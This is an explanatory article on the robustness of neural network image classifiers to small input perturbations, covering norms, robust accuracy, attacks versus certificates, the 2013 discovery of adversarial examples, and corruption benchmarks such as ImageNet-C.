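# Robustness of neural network classifiers to small changes in their inputs

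## What it means to be robust near an input

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right labels on a large collection of example images. Developers then test the network on a separate collection from the same source, called a test set. The share of test images that the network labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

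Clean accuracy measures how well a classifier labels the test images, not how well it labels images close to them. A network can confidently recognise a panda in a photograph and mislabel an altered copy that no person could tell from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such copies adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In robustness tests, the term means a misclassified input found by deliberately searching near a correctly classified one. The title *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the subject is still active.

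A classifier is robust near an input if it gives the correct label to every input close to that one. The definition doesn't specify what "close" means or who decides the correct label for an image that nobody has looked at. Much of the difficulty in the field comes from having to cover every nearby input, because there are far too many to check one by one.

### Images, scores and gradients

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and one brightness value per pixel, which makes 784 numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value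 lies between 0 and 1. The image is then a point x in the box [0,1]ᵈ, where d is 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the smallest change the file can record is 1/255, or about 0.004.

From x the network computes one score for each of the m classes. These scores, z₁(x) to zₘ(x), are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(zₖ(x)) / (exp(z₁(x)) + … + exp(zₘ(x)))

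The predicted label f(x) is the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit, and the confidence is that probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.936. The formula guarantees that the probabilities are positive and add up to one, but not that a prediction with a confidence of 0.94 has a 94% chance of being right.

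Anyone who has the weights can also compute how fast an output changes as each pixel value changes. These d rates form the gradient of the output with respect to the input. (Training uses a different gradient, which holds the image fixed and varies the weights.) A small change δ to the image changes the output by roughly the sum of each rate times the change in that pixel value, so a small step raises the output fastest in the direction of the gradient and lowers it fastest in the opposite direction.

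For a linear score g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, the same at every image. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked it out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1:

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ hₖ(1 − hₖ) vₖᵢ

Here hₖ is the activation of hidden unit k, vₖᵢ is the weight from pixel i to that unit, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the output. The sum runs over every path from the pixel to the output. The factor g(1 − g) scales the whole gradient, and it is only about 0.001 when the output is 0.999. A very confident network can therefore have an almost flat output, and a search that follows the gradient may get hardly any guidance.

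### The size of a change

The perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x between a changed image x′ and the original x. Researchers measure its size with one of four norms, and the size of the same perturbation can differ greatly between them. The last column of the table below shows the sizes when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, about 3% of the full brightness range.

| Norm | Definition | Size of the example change |
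|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of pixels that change | 1,024 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | 1.74 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.031 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double its L0 value, but it is still called one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change, and the table uses the same convention.

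A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, so changing each one by 8/255 gives a faint change to the whole picture with an L2 length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three values from 0 to 1, which has an L2 length of √3, or about 1.73. An L2 limit of 1.74 therefore allows either change, while an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first.

A robustness test fixes a norm and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size that it allows. The permitted images form the ball of radius ε around x:

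B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε}

The "ball" of points within ε of x is round only in L2. In L∞ it is a cube, because each value can change by up to ε independently of the others. Tests on images also require the changed input x′ to stay inside [0,1]ᵈ, so that it remains a valid image.

Budgets in different norms are not comparable as numbers. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, set out the inequalities that connect them:

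‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

At the same ε, the L∞ ball contains the L2 ball, which contains the L1 ball. A classifier that makes no error within an L∞ distance of 0.5 therefore makes none within an L2 distance of 0.5. The reverse does not follow, because a perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can be up to √3072, or about 55, times longer in L2 than in L∞. This is why typical values of ε are much smaller for L∞ than for L2.

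### Minimum distance and robust accuracy

People have labelled the test images but not the images around them, so tests rely on a working assumption that every image in the ball has the same correct label as the image at its centre. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that a small perturbation cannot change what an image shows. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes the practice as spreading labels from known points to nearby unknown ones, and calls the resulting test a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard to win. On this view, the budget should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, whether or not a person can see the change. The assumption can fail for some images and budgets.

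The distance over which we can safely assume that an input keeps its label depends on the norm. Goodfellow compared pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in L2 was a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 left it recognisable as a 4 but moved it 4.8 in L2, further than the distance between the closest pair. In L∞, the noise moved the 4 by only 0.3, while the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart. For these images, at least, L∞ separates harmless changes from changes of class better than L2 does.

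With labels settled, the remaining definitions follow quickly. The error set is the set of all inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For a test image x with correct label y, the minimum distance is the distance to the nearest of those errors:

r(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ in [0,1]ᵈ with f(x′) ≠ y

If the classifier already gets x wrong, r(x) is 0.

For a two-class linear classifier, the distance from x to the decision boundary has an exact formula if one ignores the limits of the box. Göpfert and colleagues give the L2 distance as |w·x + b| divided by the L2 norm of w. For L∞ the divisor is the L1 norm of w, and for L1 it is the largest absolute weight. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score w·x + b of 1, the boundary is 1/5 = 0.20 away in L2, 1/7 ≈ 0.14 away in L∞ and 1/4 = 0.25 away in L1. No such formula applies to a neural network's boundary, which bends, often in many places.

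Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of the n test images whose nearest error lies further away than ε:

R(ε) = (number of test images with r(x) > ε) / n

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this form. At ε = 0 it is ordinary clean accuracy.

Suppose five test images have minimum distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. The classifier gets the first image wrong even when it is unchanged, so the robust accuracy R(0) is 4/5. A budget of 0.25 is large enough to cause an error on the second image as well, so R(0.25) is 3/5. A budget of 0.5 adds the third image, so R(0.5) is 2/5. With a budget of 1, only the last image is classified correctly under every allowed change, so R(1) is 1/5.

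Plotting R(ε) against ε gives the robustness curve. In the example, it falls in steps of 1/5, one at each minimum distance, and reaches zero at 1.2. The curve cannot rise, because a larger ball contains every error that a smaller one does. Göpfert and colleagues, among others, plot the share of errors instead, so their curve rises. The idea is older than the work on deep networks. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes "security evaluation curves", which plot a classifier's accuracy against the strength of simulated attacks.

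*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that the average or median minimum distance is another common summary. In the example, the average is 0.44, which equals the area under the robustness curve, and the median is 0.3. The average can mislead. If the last image's nearest error moved from 1.2 to 2.2, the average would rise to 0.64, but the classifier would be no more robust at any budget up to 1. Robust accuracy at a single budget can also mislead, because the curves of two classifiers can cross, and which classifier looks more robust then depends on the budget. The whole curve contains more information than either summary.

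### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

All these quantities depend on r(x), which nobody can compute for most networks. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel value can move up to eight steps in either direction, so it can take 17 different values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ball around it contains about 10³⁷⁸⁰ distinct images, too many to check one by one.

Randomly sampling nearby inputs is unlikely to find errors if they are rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Researchers therefore use attacks, which are deliberate searches for errors, usually guided by gradients.

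If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.4 from x, the nearest error is at most 0.4 away. It may be closer, because the attack may have missed a better solution, so 0.4 is an upper bound on r(x). Similarly, across a test set, every error that an attack finds within the budget is real, but an image that survives may still have an error within the budget that the attack missed. The share of images that survive is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

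A proof can give a lower bound on r(x). If someone proves that the network gives the correct label everywhere within 0.2 of x, then r(x) is at least 0.2, and no future attack can change that. Such a proof is called a certificate. The share of test images with a certificate at budget ε is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because images without one may also be robust.

The table below adds invented results of an attack and of a proof method to the five test images.

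| Image | Proved error-free up to | True minimum distance | Nearest error found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a budget of 0.35, the true robust accuracy is 2/5. The attack misses the error near image 3 and gives an estimate of 3/5, while the certificates cover only image 5 and guarantee 1/5. In practice the middle column is unknown, so we can say only that the robust accuracy lies between 1/5 and 3/5. Many papers have reported only the attack's optimistic figure.

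On very small networks, researchers have measured the distance to the nearest error almost exactly. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) attacked an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units to get a starting distance, then used a verification program to check for errors within a smaller distance. The program returned either a closer error or a proof that there was none within that distance, and they repeated the check until the upper and lower bounds were within 0.001 of each other. Only 38 of the 90 L∞ searches finished. In those, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.042, close to the true average minimum of 0.038. But in many individual cases the nearest error was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

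Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did the same for robust accuracy. For one MNIST classifier and an L∞ budget of 0.1, they found a misclassified input within that budget for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the others. The classifier's robust accuracy on the test set is therefore known to be 95.62% at that budget. For most larger networks, the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy still differ.

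### Kinds of search

In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways to search for a perturbation that causes an error. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest such perturbation. A fixed-budget attack looks for any such perturbation inside a given ball, usually by maximizing the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. Because a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, it can be used to estimate the whole robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve, which is enough if only one budget matters.

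Attacks also differ in how much access the searcher has to the network. In a white-box attack, the searcher knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the searcher can only submit images and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the searcher sees the network's confidence scores or logits, and decision-based attacks, where the searcher sees only the final label.

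White-box access fits the definition of robustness, even if it seems to give an attacker an unrealistic advantage. Whether an error exists near x does not depend on who is looking for it, and more information makes it easier to find. Carlini and colleagues point out that if no white-box search can succeed, no black-box search can either. A white-box search may still succeed where a black-box search fails. They also cite the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

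The last distinction concerns the wrong answer that the searcher wants. An untargeted search accepts any wrong label, and a targeted search needs one particular label. The difference can matter a great deal in practice. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who gains nothing from being mistaken for just anyone and has to pass for a person with access. If r(x, t) is the distance to the nearest image that the network labels t, then

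r(x) = the smallest r(x, t) over all wrong labels t

so the untargeted distance is never larger than any targeted one. Carlini and Wagner accordingly treat an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. On CIFAR-10 that takes nine searches per image, and on a task with a thousand classes it takes 999. Robust accuracy counts errors of any kind, so it depends on the untargeted distance.

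### The discovery of 2013

Deliberate evasion of classifiers predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. In 2013 two groups independently developed a more general method that uses the gradient of the classifier's output to decide how to change the input.

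Biggio and colleagues, who published first, set a maximum distance from the original and searched within it for the input that the classifier would misclassify most confidently. In a demonstration on MNIST, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. Their main experiment attacked classifiers that detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Removing keywords can break a file, so the attack could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear classifier.

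The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped early. Once they added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling known harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often. The first attack had missed errors that were within reach, so it had given only a loose upper bound on the smallest change that would cause one.

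In a paper that appeared late in the year, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that would make a deep network give it a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and looked almost identical to it. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". The average root-mean-square distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel value, or less than two of the 255 steps of brightness.

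In their MNIST experiments, one small network had a test error of only 1.64%. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%, while random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger change, caused no errors. When noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of them correctly.

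Some of the errors also carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They made adversarial examples for a network trained on one half, enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, and tested the examples on a network trained on the other half. That network misclassified 43% of them, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Someone without access to a network's weights can therefore train a substitute and make adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the original network.

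Szegedy and colleagues found these results puzzling, because a network that generalises well to new test images should not fail on images that look the same as those. As a possible explanation, they suggested that the images that cause these errors might be extremely improbable, so that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every test image. They said they did not know how often such images occur.

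## Perturbed test sets as different test distributions

A good test score is evidence only about images from the same source as the test set. Altered images come from a different source, even when nobody can see the alteration, and a classifier that does well on one source may do badly on another. This partly explains what puzzled Szegedy and colleagues, which was that a network with a good test score could misclassify images altered in this way.

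The test set is a random sample from a probability distribution P, the test distribution, over pairs (x, y) of an image and its correct label. Any rule that changes images, such as "add random noise to every pixel", defines a second distribution Q, the perturbed test distribution. To sample from Q, we draw a pair (x, y) from P, use the rule to turn x into x′, and keep the label y.

Applying the rule to every image in a test set therefore gives a random sample from Q. The share of these images that a classifier labels correctly estimates its accuracy under Q, just as clean accuracy estimates its accuracy under P. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points in both cases.

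An image can be very rare under P and common under Q. Adversarial examples, for example, may be extremely improbable under P, but every successful attack produces one.

### What the new distribution depends on

If the rule is a random corruption, it doesn't depend on the classifier, so every classifier is tested on the same Q. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the probability that a random image from the corrupted distribution lies outside the classifier's error set. It uses the term adversarial robustness for robust accuracy. Both quantities depend on the same error set, but corruption robustness depends on how much of Q the set covers, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the set comes to clean images.

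An attack computed separately for each classifier gives each one its own test distribution Q. If two networks have robust accuracies of 60% and 65%, these are accuracies under two different distributions, each chosen to be as bad as possible for that network. The comparison is fair only if the attack finds errors about equally well in both, because a network on which the search works poorly gets an easier test.

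Researchers also compute adversarial examples against one network, store them, and test other networks on the stored images. Q is the same for every network tested, but it depends on the source network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with five ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, and four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Perturbations made against one ResNet worked much better on the other ResNets than on the transformers. Q also depends on how the source network was trained. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations made against adversarially trained networks fooled other models more often than perturbations made against standard ones. A network can therefore score well on a stored set because it differs from the source network, even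 if it has just as many errors of its own close to the original images.

### Worst-case error as error under a distribution

Worst-case error at budget ε is one minus the robust accuracy, and it equals the largest ordinary error under any distribution close enough to P. To make "close enough" precise, we need a distance between distributions.

The distribution P can be pictured as a pile of sand in which each grain is an input with a label attached. There are usually many ways to move the grains to turn P into Q, and each has a longest move. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, W∞(P, Q), is the smallest possible length of that longest move.

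Suppose P has half its points at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan for turning P into Q moves every point right by 1, so its longest move is 1. Another moves the points at 0 to 2 and leaves the rest in place, so its longest move is 2. Ignoring labels, the distance is the smaller of these, 1. Now suppose P has cats at 0 and dogs at 1, while Q has dogs at 1 and cats at 2. Each point keeps its label when it moves, so only the second plan is allowed, and the distance is 2.

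For any classifier f and budget ε, the result is

worst-case error of f within ε = largest error of f under any Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε

One half of the proof shows that some allowed Q reaches the worst-case error. For each pair (x, y) from P, we construct Q by moving x to an error within ε of it if there is one, and leaving x where it is otherwise. No input moves further than ε and every label stays the same, so Q is within ε of P. Under Q, f misclassifies every input that had an error within ε. It classifies the rest correctly, because an input that was already wrong would have an error at distance 0. The error under Q is therefore the worst-case error.

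It remains to show that no allowed Q can give a higher error than the worst-case error. Any allowed Q is within ε of P, so it has a plan that moves no input further than ε. Each pair (x′, y) from Q therefore comes from a pair (x, y) from P, with x′ at most ε from x. If f gets x′ wrong, then x has an error within ε and counts towards the worst-case error. The error under Q therefore cannot be larger than the worst-case error.

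Zhu, Zhang and Evans prove the result this way in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020). They state it in terms of the distribution of inputs alone, but in their proof each input keeps its label. Pydi and Jog make this condition explicit in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (2019) by measuring the distance separately within each class. They also allow random perturbations and loss functions other than the error rate. They show that if there are plans whose longest moves are arbitrarily close to ε, there is also a plan whose longest move is exactly ε.

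The condition on labels is essential. Suppose the input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, 0 is labeled "cat" and 1 is labeled "dog", and a classifier gets both right. Swapping the labels leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so a distance that ignored labels would be 0, but the classifier's error would rise from 0% to 100%.

*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for continuous functions and losses, in which the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average loss under a single shifted distribution within W∞ distance ε of P. That distribution depends on the function being tested, as it does when an attack is recomputed for each classifier.

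Because of this equivalence, robust accuracy gives a guarantee about many tests. If a classifier has a true robust accuracy of 70% at budget ε, its accuracy is at least 70% under every rule that moves inputs by at most ε and keeps their labels, including random noise within the budget, stored adversarial examples and attacks not yet invented. The guarantee does not cover larger changes, and it requires the true robust accuracy or a proved lower bound on it. An estimate from an attack is not enough.

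### An example on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those below 0.5 have the label "left" and the others "right". A classifier puts the boundary at 0.52, so it gets the inputs between 0.5 and 0.52 wrong, and its clean error is 2%.

Next, we add random noise drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 and keep the original labels. A left point can cross 0.52 only if it starts above 0.47. Its chance of crossing rises from 0 at 0.47 to 0.3 at 0.5, averaging 0.15. These points make up 3% of the inputs, so they contribute an error of 0.45%. A right point's chance of ending up below 0.52 falls from 0.7 at 0.5 to 0 at 0.57, averaging 0.35. These points make up 7% of the inputs, so they contribute 2.45%. The total error is 2.9%, only 0.9 percentage points above the clean error, partly because the noise moves some of the misclassified points to the correct side.

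A deliberate search with the same budget of 0.05 can push every left point above 0.47 across the classifier's boundary, which misclassifies 3% of all points. It can also push every right point between 0.52 and 0.57 down across the boundary, which adds 5%. The 2% that were already wrong stay wrong, so the worst-case error is 10%, more than three times the error under random noise of the same maximum size.

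The table compares this classifier with one whose boundary is in the right place. The stored set contains the worst-case points for the 0.52 classifier, each moved only as far as necessary.

| Test distribution | Error with boundary at 0.52 | Error with boundary at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 2% | 0% |
| Random noise up to 0.05 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Stored set made against the 0.52 classifier | 10% | 3% |
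| Worst case within 0.05 | 10% | 10% |

On the stored set, the 0.50 classifier gets only the left points wrong, because the right points were moved only to just below 0.52, where it still labels them correctly. A new search against this classifier finds errors for 10% of the inputs, so its 3% error on the stored set is not evidence of a large improvement.

The perfect classifier's worst-case error of 10% is the lowest possible in this example. Each left point between 0.4 and 0.5 can be paired with the right point 0.1 above it. Both can move 0.05 to the point halfway between them, where the classifier can give only one label, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two. These pairs cover 20% of the inputs, so the worst-case error is at least 10%. Pydi and Jog generalise this kind of argument to a formula for the lowest worst-case error that any two-class classifier can achieve.

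The 10% comes from the assumption that each point keeps its original label when it moves. A point that moves from 0.48 to 0.52 has crossed the true boundary, but its correct label in the test is still "left". If we relabelled each point by its new position, the 0.50 classifier would never be wrong. The worst-case error of the 0.52 classifier would be 12%, because every point between 0.45 and 0.57 can reach the strip that it mislabels. For images, keeping the original labels is reasonable when the budget is much smaller than the distance between classes, as it was for the MNIST digits that Goodfellow compared in L∞.

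The example also shows why the equivalence requires a limit on the longest distance any point moves, rather than on the average distance. If the budget of 0.05 applied to the average, a search could leave most points alone and move others by as much as 0.22. The error of the 0.52 classifier could then reach about 45%. Pydi and Jog prove that a limit on the average distance always allows at least as much error as an equal limit on the longest distance.

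### ImageNet-C

The best-known test of random corruption uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions to its validation images and published the result as ImageNet-C:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
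- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 perturbed test sets, or 75 different Qs. At the lowest level the corruption is barely visible, and at the highest it nearly destroys the image. Some corruptions also vary at random from image to image, so each foggy image has a different pattern of fog.

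Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would give the harder corruptions more weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a 2012 network. If E(s, c) is a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

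A network can improve its mCE just by being more accurate on all images. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting the clean error from each error rate, for both the network and AlexNet, before dividing the network's result by AlexNet's. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 40% on clean images to an average of 80% under some corruption, while a newer network's rises from 20% to 62%. The newer network's corruption error is 62/80, or 77.5%, which is better than AlexNet's 100%. Its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, because its error rose by 42 points and AlexNet's by 40.

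Something very similar happened with real networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50's error rate on clean images was little more than half of AlexNet's, but it lost slightly more accuracy when the images were corrupted. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, so the two kinds of test can rank networks differently.

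Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how networks perform on corruptions absent from their training data, so they discouraged training on the 15 types. They supplied four others, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for developers to use while tuning their methods.

That rule has become hard to follow, because developers now train many networks on billions of images from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, one such collection. They tested 58 vision models and saw scores level off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. The models may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or they may only have seen similar corruptions during training.

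To tell these apart, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines. The models' scores varied widely, but the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions. People still did better when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich had described the networks of the time as "decidedly subhuman".

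In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), more training data reduced errors much more on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, than on ImageNet-C. The suggested explanation, which is a conjecture, is that standard training sets contain art but few corrupted images. Li and colleagues, by contrast, looked for corrupted images in LAION and found them. The two findings may also simply reflect different training sets. The vision transformers in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) were still below the ceiling, labelling between 71% and 75% of ImageNet-C correctly.

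### Whether gains carry over

A network that improves under one Q may not improve under another. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took a vision transformer that already classified ImageNet and trained it further on 10,000 blurred images. Its accuracy on new blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but its accuracy on noisy images hardly changed. Training on noise helped with noise but not with blur. Neither kind of training noticeably harmed accuracy elsewhere. The experiment covers only one network and two corruptions, but the result is consistent with what Li and colleagues found when they trained a large model on their own distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. They did this only to check that the distorted images were still recognisable,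 and they warn against using the distortions for training because a high score would then mean little.

In other cases, training on one type of perturbation does affect robustness to others. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that training on striped perturbations made with Gabor filters improved robustness to several other types, including elastic distortion and perturbations limited by a norm. Training on L1 perturbations helped with geometric and weather changes, but training on JPEG compression or wood textures made networks less robust to other perturbations. The ranking of networks can also depend on the strength of a single type of shift, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) found for some of the gradual shifts it tested. A claim that one network is "more robust" than another therefore needs to specify the test distribution.

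Most of these perturbations are synthetic, but users of a classifier usually care more about natural changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites earlier work that found only a weak correlation between robustness to synthetic corruptions and robustness to natural changes. It also cites a later study that found a much stronger correlation when the tests covered a broad range of corruptions.

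Synthetic tests can help predict which individual images a classifier will get wrong. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, used pictures that had been photographed again from a screen or a paper print. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it labelled correctly, ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under 18 synthetic corruptions, and checked which ones it got wrong after rephotographing. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures for screens and 45% for prints. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the clean image contained 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would contain 20% on average. Under the harshest print conditions, the ranking was barely better than chance.

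### The argument for testing many distributions

In 2019 one of the researchers behind ImageNet-C and one of Ford's co-authors argued that the field had concentrated too much on small perturbations. They were commenting on a paper that attributed adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that help predict the label but that people do not notice. They saw this as a special case of what research on changing distributions had already found, that networks rely on superficial patterns and fail when a change of distribution breaks them. An adversarial example results from searching for the worst such change.

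To show that the patterns can be invisible to people, they described networks trained and tested on images filtered to keep only the finest detail. The images looked plain grey, yet the networks labelled half of the ImageNet test images correctly. They also pointed out that adversarial training, which improves robustness to small perturbations, can make a network worse in other conditions. In one case it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that such a network relies on different superficial patterns and is not robust in general. They argued that researchers should build harder and more varied test sets, because attacks will keep revealing errors as long as networks perform poorly when the distribution changes.

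The fog result is consistent with the Wasserstein equivalence. Fog changes pixel values by far more than the usual perturbation budgets, so robust accuracy at those budgets does not guarantee accuracy on foggy images. A varied set of corruptions cannot replace a worst-case test, because a classifier can do well on average under every corruption and still have an error close to most images. Defences against small perturbations do not always make a classifier worse on other kinds of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already broken, on short sequences of frames in which an image changes slightly from one to the next. It lowered the rate of flips in the network's predictions by 41%.

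The researchers whose paper had prompted the comment published a reply alongside it. They agreed that norm-bounded perturbations are a very small part of the changes networks should withstand. But their aim had been to show that networks rely on patterns people cannot perceive, and small perturbations were enough for that. If other kinds of perturbation exposed more such patterns, that would support their argument. They disagreed that the field already understood sensitivity to noise in this way. Most researchers, they wrote, had treated it as a defect that would disappear as networks improved, and had not considered that it might come from patterns that are useful for prediction.

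## Errors in random noise and the distance to the nearest error

The small MNIST network that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood random noise but failed under perturbations chosen to cause errors, which were little more than half as large. Random noise spreads even a large change over hundreds or thousands of directions, so hardly any of it moves the image towards the nearest error, whereas a deliberate search puts all of the change in that direction.

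### The half-space model

Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers near a clean image x₀ is flat, as it is for a two-class linear classifier. The error set is then a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of the boundary. Let d be the L2 distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let u be the unit vector pointing straight at it. A perturbation δ causes an error if it moves the image further than d in direction u, that is, if u·δ > d, regardless of how far it moves the image perpendicular to u.

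Now let δ be Gaussian noise, so that each of the n pixel values changes by an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The movement towards the boundary is the weighted sum u₁δ₁ + … + uₙδₙ, which is also normally distributed. Its variance is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. Its standard deviation is therefore σ, however many pixels the image has.

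Let Φ(t) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most t:

Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−s²/2) ds, with s running from −∞ to t

The error rate in noise, μ, is the probability that u·δ exceeds d:

μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ) = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for error rates below ½, so d is positive.

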